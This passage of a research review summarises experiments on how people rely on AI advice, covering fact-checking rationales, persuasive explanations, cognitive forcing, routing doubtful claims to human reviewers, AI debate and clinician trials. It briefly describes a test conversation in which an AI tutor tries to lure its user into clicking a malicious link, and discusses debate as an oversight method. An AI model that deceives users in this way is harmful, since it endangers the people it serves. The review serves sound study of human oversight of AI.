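The method then examines the model's attention weights, which record how strongly it connects one word with another. It uses them to pick out pairs of phrases that seem to have influenced the verdict, one from the claim and one from a document, or one from each of two documents. Another language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated, and the original model then writes an explanation around the three most important pairs. For the pool, a good explanation might contrast the claim's "failed its water inspection" with the inspector's "passed", and the claim's stated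 cause with the notice's "leaking roof", so that the editor would know which two lines to read.

The actual explanations were less clear. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. A document denied that a professor had said this. The uncertainty explanation correctly listed the denial as evidence against the claim, but it also listed the words "never generate", from the same sentence, as evidence for the claim. Some participants found explanations of this type contradictory and confusing.

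Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations reflect what drives the model's uncertainty. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, measured how much the entropy changed, and recorded whether the explanation mentioned the new word. Faithful explanations should mention influential words more often. The correlation between entropy change and mentions, on a scale from −1 to 1, was between −0.13 and −0.03 for explanations from an ordinary prompt and between 0.005 and 0.10 for CLUE. CLUE's explanations are better, but they still leave most of the uncertainty unexplained.

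They also had 12 people rank three explanations for each of 40 claims. A CLUE explanation came first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion, including 68% for overall quality and 73% for helpfulness. Two of the three explanations came from versions of CLUE, so random ranking would have put one of them first 67% of the time. The raters only ranked the explanations, whereas the experiment with 208 people measured decisions. In that experiment, the group with uncertainty explanations used the fewest wrong verdicts (32%) and the fewest right ones (71%), but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from chance.

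### A rationale that helped

So far, rationales have either misled people or left their decisions unchanged. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, including one in which a rationale helped a great deal. Eighty students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The questions ask for the logical consequences or weaknesses of a short argument. The researchers chose six questions that the AI, ChatGPT-5, would get right and four that it would get wrong, and they paid the students for each correct answer.

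| What students saw | Acceptance rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Acceptance and recovery both rose, so the students must have used the AI's reasons to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and were not merely persuaded by them. This was also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, but it still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

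Every recovery rate in the table depends on the same four wrong answers. If ChatGPT-5's reasoning contained an obvious slip on one of them, that could have raised the rate for a whole group of 20 students. The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot strictly establish complementarity, although the other groups' scores make it unlikely that students would have reached 72.5% unaided. The paper also gives identical test statistics for the differences in recovery and in accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error. The gap in accuracy is large, but another team should repeat the experiment with more questions before anyone builds on the result.

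The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which a person works out the missing picture in a grid of shapes. A hundred students attempted ten hard puzzles, again with an AI that was right on six. They scored 24.6% without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, whatever accompanied its answer. Students who read a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

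In a smaller experiment, 27 students worked on puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed their confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

Cohen and colleagues think that written reasons may suit verbal arguments better than shapes, because a student has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture before checking it. Vasconcelos and colleagues had a similar result with written directions through a maze. But the two tasks also used different models, and the quality of the probabilities differed. For the puzzles, the probabilities were spread over several options, which could show a student that the AI was unsure. On the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 often gave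 a wrong answer a very high probability, so the probability was little use as a warning.

The researchers also used the existing answers to calculate how accurate the puzzle results would have been if the AI's answer had counted whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and the student's answer had counted otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same students decided everything themselves. This figure is a benchmark, because the design itself was not tested. The design would also take final authority away from the person whenever the AI looks confident.

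Unlike most claims, an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the answer. A reader who doubts a step in the rationale can reread the argument and see whether the step follows. The pool claim is closer to an LSAT question when the inspector's report and the council notice are on the screen. Without them, the editor can check only whether the rationale is consistent with itself.

### Persuasive rationales

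In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the tone of a language model's explanations. They gave 320 people short profiles and asked them to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Its predictions were right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. People learned the correct answer after each of 20 decisions.

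The researchers had predicted that more persuasive text would make people follow the AI more often and judge claims less accurately. People followed the AI more when it explained its prediction, but the only clear increase was between the prediction alone and the neutral explanations (p = 0.03). The increase tapered off with extreme persuasion, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions (p = 0.44).

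It seems odd that people could follow a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. With two possible answers, if people follow the AI's right predictions *x* points more often and its wrong ones *y* points more often, their accuracy changes by *px* − (1 − *p*)*y*, where *p* is the share of its predictions that are right. With *p* = 0.7, a five-point rise in both would add two points of accuracy. For accuracy to stay exactly level, *y* would have to be more than twice *x*, meaning that the explanations mostly persuaded people to accept the AI's errors. An unplanned analysis suggests this may have happened, since following rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. But a two-point gain would also be easy to miss with 80 people per type of explanation, so the data don't exclude an equal rise.

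About 30% of people outperformed the AI when shown the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% when shown either persuasive version, but this difference could be due to chance. Extremely persuasive text made people take longer to decide after they finished reading.

Nothing in a student's profile could prove a prediction right or wrong. A student who studies for seven hours a week and has never failed a class will probably pass, but the explanation could only draw on facts that were already on the screen. By Fok and Weld's account, such an explanation can do little except persuade. That makes it a poor substitute for a rationale about the pool, where the council's notice shows whether the claim is true.

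### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Most of these experiments required an answer, whereas a fact-checker can decline to judge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants leave any question unanswered. Their five experiments, with 3,132 people, asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would get wrong, and it almost always did. The results therefore show how people respond to bad advice, not how good AI advice usually is.

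In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Three larger experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
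|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request; confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
| AI on request; confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| AI on request; reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% |
| AI on request; reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| AI advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| AI advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on the screen automatically, as it does in many claim-checking tools. Among people with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were right without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI group answered more questions and got fewer right, so the advice must have led people to answer wrongly some questions they would otherwise have got right. Average confidence, which only one experiment measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. That is about two and a half times as high, although the increase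 is described as nearly double in the paper's abstract.

Putting money at stake helped a little. People who risked losing ten cents asked for advice on 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.3 to 5.4, and more of their answers were right. But in the experiment with reminders, people with AI and money at stake still lost an average of about six cents a question. They declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and got 76% wrong. Those without AI declined 41%, got 27% right and lost about half a cent a question.

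The participants may have been sensible to follow the AI, even though its advice was bad. They didn't know that someone had picked the questions to defeat it, and if AI systems had usually given them good answers in the past, following this one was a reasonable bet. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following bad advice cannot count as sensible delegation, but by the standard Fok and Weld propose, which judges people by what they could know at the time, many participants did nothing foolish. The effect of money does suggest that some had doubts they were not acting on. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same degree when the AI is usually right. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, their paper had not yet gone through peer review.

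Saying "I don't know" about a film is also different from labelling a claim "not enough evidence", which is a judgement about documents. These participants had no documents and could only report whether they remembered the answer. Still, if the Millbrook search had returned only the inspector's report, a confident "supported" on the screen would have made the right label, "not enough evidence", harder to choose.

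### Why the results differ

| Experiment | AI answers that were right | What people could check the answer against | Effect of adding a rationale to a bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 78% | Ten Wikipedia paragraphs, in some groups | Not tested |
| Warren and colleagues | 50% | Two documents on the same page | No clear change in use of the AI; less evidence opened |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | 60% | The question itself | More right answers kept, more wrong ones corrected |
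| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | 60% | The puzzle itself, after translating words into shapes | No clear change |
| Marusich and colleagues | About 70% | A profile that could not settle the answer | More reliance, same accuracy |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Almost none | Nothing on the screen | Not tested |

Some of the conflict arises because the findings rest on different comparisons. The finding that wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy below their unaided level comes from comparing showing people an AI's answer and reasons against giving them no AI help. The finding that rationales made no difference comes from comparing one AI display with another. Both can be true if the AI's verdict causes most of the drop in accuracy and the rationale adds little to it.

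The answer options explain part of the remaining difference. People accepted 65% of GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts when they saw its explanation and 57% when they also had the paragraphs, but used only 36% of Qwen's. The "Do more research" option probably made refusal easier, and people also refused more of Qwen's right verdicts (27%, against 13% of GPT-3.5's). But general reluctance can't be the whole reason, because people also separated right verdicts from wrong ones better. They accepted right verdicts more often than wrong ones by 22 percentage points with GPT-3.5's explanation, 30 with the paragraphs added, and 38 in the later experiment. Qwen's certainty figures can't account for this, since the design made them equally high for right and wrong verdicts. The improvement most likely came from the evidence, which was easier to reach and much shorter than ten paragraphs, though the claims and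 models also differed.

Letting people decline to answer is not enough if they have no evidence to check the AI's advice against. The film experiments offered this option on every question, but people with AI rarely used it. They had no document that could have contradicted the advice, and nobody had told them that their job was to decide whether the AI was good enough to use.

The effect of written reasons depends on the task, largely as Fok and Weld's theory predicts. They helped most on the LSAT, where a reader could check each step against the text, and did least for accuracy where the facts on the screen did not settle the answer. The puzzle results fit only if the effort of checking also counts, as the cost-benefit theory proposes. This interpretation was made after the results were known and relies on a few experiments, one of which had only four wrong answers.

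The influence of the model is harder to judge, because no experiment kept the claims fixed while changing the model. People could detect GPT-3.5's errors because it contradicted itself. Its successors may do so less often, which would lower recovery among people who see only a rationale. But better models may also write reasons that are easier to follow and therefore easier to fault, as ChatGPT-5 perhaps did on the LSAT. To separate these causes, researchers would have to use the same claims and independently vary the model, the presence of the documents and the option to decline.

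## Experiments on who judges first and who judges what

A newspaper can keep the same screen but have an editor give her own verdict before she sees the AI's. It can also have her judge only the doubtful claims, or only the doubtful parts of a claim. Either change might preserve the independent judgement that people tend to lose when they see the AI's verdict from the start.

### Answering before the AI

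A *cognitive forcing function*, such as a doctor's checklist, interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think it through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, built three of them into a tool that gave AI advice. The first made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

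The 199 crowdworkers looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that was similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

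| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, though still far less often than people who had no AI. Their accuracy across all meals hardly changed, so they must have done worse when the AI was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. A loss of five points when the AI is right and a gain of 19 points when it is wrong cancel out if the AI is right about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by two or three points.

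These figures pool the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly, so they do not isolate the effect of answering first. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, versus 2.64), but were not significantly less trusting of them or less willing to use them. The people who liked and trusted the tool most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, which is a reason not to choose a design by its popularity.

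Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. Only those people clearly improved at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, both groups improved by about the same amount at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%).

Later work applies the idea to language models. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on writing with AI, describes a similar trade-off. The interruption must be strong enough to make people think critically, but too much can tire them, lower their performance or reduce their trust.

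### Specialists who rarely changed their minds

Crowdworkers have little expertise to rely on when they answer first. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two orders of steps with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them.

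When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had answered first (p = 0.07). The effect of the flags is clearer among findings close to the AI's cut-off. The AI flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%, so a finding at 59% should look much like one at 61%. Yet the reporting rate jumped at the cut-off by an estimated 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the flags at once, and by 11 points among those who had answered first (p < 0.01). The flags influenced reporting much less for findings that needed immediate treatment, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

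Fogliato and colleagues compared accuracy on the findings that radiologists seldom dispute. When the AI was right, those who answered first scored 94% and the others 96%. When it was wrong, they scored 66% and the others 62%. The pattern matches the one for meals, but both the differences and the groups were small. Over all findings, the two groups scored 90% and 91%, and the AI scored 94%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because only 7% of the findings were present, so marking everything absent would have scored 93%.

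The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. They revised about 5% of their answers where they disagreed with the AI. Answering first therefore protected their judgement largely because they rarely acted on the AI's answers. They also rated its advice as less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

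The extra step did not add noticeable time. The two groups' median times per X-ray were 139 and 152 seconds, and their averages were 189 and 191 seconds, but individual speeds varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

An editor who commits to "supported" on the pool claim before seeing the AI's "contradicted" may be just as reluctant to reconsider. The newspaper could require her to reread the evidence whenever she and the AI disagree, but that would take time. Neither experiment tested such a rule, and neither used a rationale written by a language model. A fluent argument might persuade more people to revise their judgments than a red flag beside a finding did, whether or not the argument was right.

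### Sending only the doubtful claims to people

If people correct few of the AI's errors when they review everything, it may be better to send them only the claims on which they are likely to beat it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth. The system worked as follows:

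1. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro splits the sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether they support each claim, and labels the sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate".
2. The model does this 50 times. A program discards the badly formatted attempts, which leaves about 33.
3. The most common label becomes the AI's verdict, and the share of attempts that agree with it becomes the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 attempts give "accurate", the confidence is 0.61.
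4. If the confidence is above 0.62, the AI's verdict stands. Otherwise, several people judge the sentence and their majority verdict stands.

The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. A majority vote of people without AI was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, or 84.7% according to an appendix. Combining the two in this way raised accuracy to 89.3% (p = 0.012), although people were less accurate than the AI overall. They only had to be more accurate on the sentences they received:

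gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy on that share − AI's accuracy on it)

The system sent people 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. People judged 71.3% of these correctly and the AI 60.5%, so sending them to people raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points.

The AI misjudged about 236 sentences, of which about 111 were among the 280 that people reviewed. The remaining 125 errors were accepted without review because the AI was confident, so even perfect reviewers could not have raised the whole system's recovery rate above 47%.

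Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it is. Other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain is not specific to 0.62. It depends on confidence tracking accuracy, which it did fairly well here.

### Quotations without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then asked what help people should get with the doubtful sentences. They assigned crowdworkers to ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives their accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences.

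| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and labels | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure follows from the others in its row.)

When the AI was right, its reasoning and labels helped people most, though the quotations also helped. When it was wrong, the reasoning and labels misled people most, and the quotations did no detectable harm. One likely reason is that the AI can reach a wrong verdict from good sources. For the pool claim, the key lines from the two documents would have given the editor the useful part of the model's work without its mistake.

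Selecting the quotations seems to have helped. People who saw only the search results, which contained more text, were right 68.7% of the time, hardly more often than people without help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its label without reasoning still did worse than unaided people, even with a confidence score (p = 0.042). Labels shown without reasoning or a score did not clearly have this effect.

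The harm from reasoning and labels is better established than the benefit of quotations. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and labels did much worse than unaided people (p < 0.001). People who saw quotations did better overall than unaided people (p = 0.023), but this was one of nine such comparisons, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for that many. Quotations were also not significantly better overall than the display with reasoning and labels.

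Sending people only the doubtful claims also changes which display is best. Compared with quotations alone, the reasoning and labels added about seven points when the AI was right and subtracted about 19 when it was wrong. These effects cancel out if the AI is right about 74% of the time. It was right on 87.7% of all the sentences but only 60.5% of the doubtful ones. A newspaper that tested displays on all its claims might therefore choose reasoning and labels, then find that they misled editors who received only the doubtful claims.

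Bonuses helped less than the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues would suggest. Jain and colleagues offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right. With the bonus, unaided people's accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and labels still followed its errors. Extra effort may not have been enough, because finding a flaw in a web search takes more skill than seeing that a path through a maze crosses a wall.

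### The effect of practice

In a later round, Jain and colleagues collected more judgements per sentence from people who saw the quotations. The whole system reached 91.3% when it used their majority verdicts on the doubtful sentences, two points more than with the verdicts of unaided people. However, the unaided verdicts came from the first round, and many people in the later round had practised the task since then.

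A final round suggests that practice accounted for much of the difference. By then, unaided people were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The combined system reached 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw quotations. The fullest display, which showed reasoning, labels and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

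The DeepMind study therefore supports sending doubtful claims to people more strongly than it supports any particular way of helping those people. A newspaper whose editors have checked claims for years may see results closer to those of the final round than the first. Its editors might gain little accuracy from the quotations, but they would have more to lose from a confident wrong label.

### When confidence is a poor guide

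In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on a wider range of questions. They used nine existing question sets, which covered factual questions, long stories, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and 420 experienced online workers answered without its help. The workers could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

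Combining people and AI was barely more accurate than using the AI alone. The AI was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, a majority vote of people on 49.9%, and the best combination on 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, and Xu and colleagues calculate that their study had very little chance of detecting an effect so small.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a system that always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored about 78%. Most of this possible gain was missed because the AI's confidence did not identify those questions well enough. On the conversations that tested for deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, since an AI that misses a deception does not become less confident because of it.

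Results were more encouraging on the set most like claim verification, 180 factual questions that called for a web search. Combining people and AI raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, about the same gain as at DeepMind, but a difference of only three questions. People tended to beat the AI on questions that one search could settle, and the AI did better when several facts had to fit together. A newspaper might use this kind of difference, along with the AI's confidence, to decide which claims to send to editors.

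### The AI's top two answers

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI's confidence was lowest. Their results cover 122 questions, 46 that the AI had answered correctly and 76 that it had answered incorrectly. Three people answered each question in each condition.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
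| The AI's top two answers, with reasons | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks shared with the AI | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

People did better when they saw the AI's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each than they did without help, and about as well as the AI (37.7%). They improved by 17.4 points when the AI was right (p = 0.006) but only 5.3 points when it was wrong (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to over-reliance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 77% when it was right.

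The result is less alarming than it sounds, because people here did no worse on the AI's errors than they would have unaided, whereas at DeepMind reasoning and labels made them worse. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain, because it is about 12 points and the paper's confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 14. The clearest finding is that two suggestions helped people recognise a right answer, but there is no reliable sign that they helped people avoid a wrong one.

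Suggestions worked best when they made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. They worked badly on tedious questions, where people used them as a shortcut. On some questions, people seemed to fix on the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right. An editor who saw "supported" listed above "contradicted" might similarly take the order to mean that the claim is supported.

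### Sharing out the parts of a question

In the other kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller tasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer any task where its confidence was below 0.8 and could comment on the rest. The model then combined everything into a final answer. On average, it created about nine tasks per question and passed fewer than two of them to people.

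This method did not produce the lopsided pattern seen with the top two answers, but it did not improve overall accuracy either. Accuracy was 26.3%, slightly below the 28.4% that people achieved unaided, although the paper's introduction describes the method as an improvement. Xu and colleagues suggest that the method avoided over-reliance because people did not see the model's answers, but they also describe a screen that showed the model's proposed answer beside each task.

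Results differed widely from this average depending on the type of question. On 20 factual questions, the majority answer among those produced with subtasks was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI. These questions often combined several facts that someone could look up separately. The pool claim is similar, because an editor can separately check whether the pool closed, whether it passed its inspection, and what reason the council gave.

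All 17 of the deception questions went wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to make its user click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model turned the conversation into ten tasks about weeds, plants and cats, so people could answer every task correctly without judging whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

This kind of division would also have failed on the pool claim if the model had assigned a high probability to the inspector's chlorine remark explaining the closure. The editor would then have received a question about something else, such as the closure date. She could have added a comment, but the model would still have produced the final verdict.

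### Debate with a human judge

In a debate, two AI models, or two copies of one model, argue for opposite verdicts, and a person decides between them. AI safety researchers have studied debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than the people do. In a debate about the pool, one model might cite the inspector's remark about chlorine, and the other might answer that the inspector passed the water and that the council blamed the roof. The editor would then have two specific statements to check.

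Two models may help the judge more than a single rationale because each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. This helps only if the judge can check which objections are sound.

Jain and colleagues, summarizing earlier experiments, report that debate has helped when the debating models had information that the judge lacked. One of the studies they cite is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. When the judge had the same information as the models, debate helped little, and further rounds of argument did not improve on the first.

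The DeepMind study also tested a simple debate without rebuttals. People saw two full outputs from the fact-checking model, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, each with search results, quotations and reasoning. They judged 64.9% of the doubtful sentences correctly. This was not significantly different from the 67.3% for unaided people, but it was worse than the 73.3% for people who saw only search results and quotations (p = 0.003).

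Debate avoided over-reliance, since people who saw it did no worse than unaided people when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but they did no better when it was right. Si and colleagues had likewise found that arguments for both sides made people less likely to follow the model whether or not it was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored the debate, which had twice as much text as the next longest display. They also had not trained the model to argue both sides, so a better debate might help more.

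These results suggest that debate would help more with a claim that depends on a 300-page report than with one that depends on two short notices. An editor can read the notices in a minute and then has the same information as the debaters. With the long report, two opposing models could point her to the few passages in dispute, as long as she could open and check them.

### Cost and final authority

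The designs differ in how much of people's time they use and in who settles the verdict.

| Design | People's time | Who settles the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before the AI (Fogliato and colleagues) | Roughly two and a half minutes per X-ray, with no clear difference from showing the AI's answers at once | The person, in every case |
| Doubtful claims to people, with quotations (Jain and colleagues) | About 26 minutes per doubtful claim, shared among six or so people; just under 4 minutes averaged over all claims | The AI for 85% of claims, a majority of people for the rest |
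| Top two answers (Xu and colleagues) | No separate figure | The person, when the system uses her answer |
| Shared subtasks (Xu and colleagues) | No separate figure | The AI, using its own and people's partial answers |
| One-round debate (Jain and colleagues) | Twice as much text as the next longest display | The person, for the claims she receives |

In the first round at DeepMind, having several people judge every sentence unaided took about 13 minutes of their combined time per sentence. Sending people only the doubtful sentences took less than a third of that time and gave more accurate results, though this saving doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model 50 times per sentence.

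A newspaper could save more by having one person, rather than several, judge each doubtful claim. That would take about four minutes per doubtful claim, or roughly 36 seconds averaged over all claims. Based on individual accuracy in the round with quotations, the whole system would then be right about 89.8% of the time, compared with 91.3% when several people voted. In Xu and colleagues' study, unaided people took about three minutes per question, which at £15 an hour comes to around 74 pence per answer.

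The designs that save time do so mainly by taking decisions away from people. If the law or the newspaper's own rules require a person to approve every verdict, the AI cannot be allowed to settle 85% of claims alone. Even on the doubtful claims, each member of a six-person panel has a vote but not the final say. Having the person answer first and using debate both leave the verdict with the person, but neither has yet clearly improved overall accuracy.

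A newspaper that needs an editor's approval for every claim could use the AI's confidence to decide what to show her. When confidence is high, it could show the label and reasoning, which would make her less likely to overturn a correct verdict. When confidence is low, it could show only the quotations. Jain and colleagues varied the display in a similar way and found no improvement over a single display, largely because the AI alone did better on the claims it was confident about than people did with any kind of help. Their comparison let the AI decide those claims alone. For a newspaper that cannot do so, the useful test would compare varied displays with a single display when editors have to judge every claim.

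## Trials with clinicians

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowdworkers or students, who had little expertise of their own. Much of the evidence about experts comes from medicine, because doctors have years of training in the judgement that a medical AI supports and normally make the final decision. A diagnosis resembles a verdict on a claim, since the AI proposes a label and the doctor accepts or replaces it. In most of the trials, doctors judge *vignettes*, short written descriptions of patients, and researchers score their answers against a known diagnosis.

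### A biased model with its flaw on display

Older medical AI systems read scans and produced a label or a probability. Any explanation was usually a coloured patch over the part of the image that had influenced the result. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. They were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each judged whether nine patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

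Predictions from the normal model, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the loss, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Yet the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the on-screen highlighting showed the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

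In the maze experiments, anyone could see that a route crossed a wall, but a clinician looking at a highlighted bone has to work out how the model used it, decide that it has no bearing on pneumonia, and then make the diagnosis without help. Highlighting also adds little when the AI works well. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with highlighting as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with highlighting, though the second increase could easily be due to chance.

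### Mammogram readers at three levels of experience

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product a good reputation, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience. The last column of the table below is an average weighted for 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

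| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The simulated AI was right on 70% of those 40 mammograms, so only the very experienced readers matched its accuracy. They accepted correct suggestions about as often as the beginners did and corrected more than twice as many wrong ones. But they still misread over half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Some of these errors may be due to harder images, because the figures compare different mammograms rather than the same ones with and without advice.

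A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's marks and once without. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called 63% of scans unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers may be due to chance.

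### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) found nearly the opposite problem. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, with an AI that gave the probability of disease. The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on one standard measure, the chance that a diseased scan gets a higher score than a healthy one. But its help did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which reports a talk by Rajpurkar.

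*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper on how people combine AI advice with their own beliefs, describes the two errors that Agarwal and colleagues identified in radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect, and overlooked how much the AI's information overlapped with their own.

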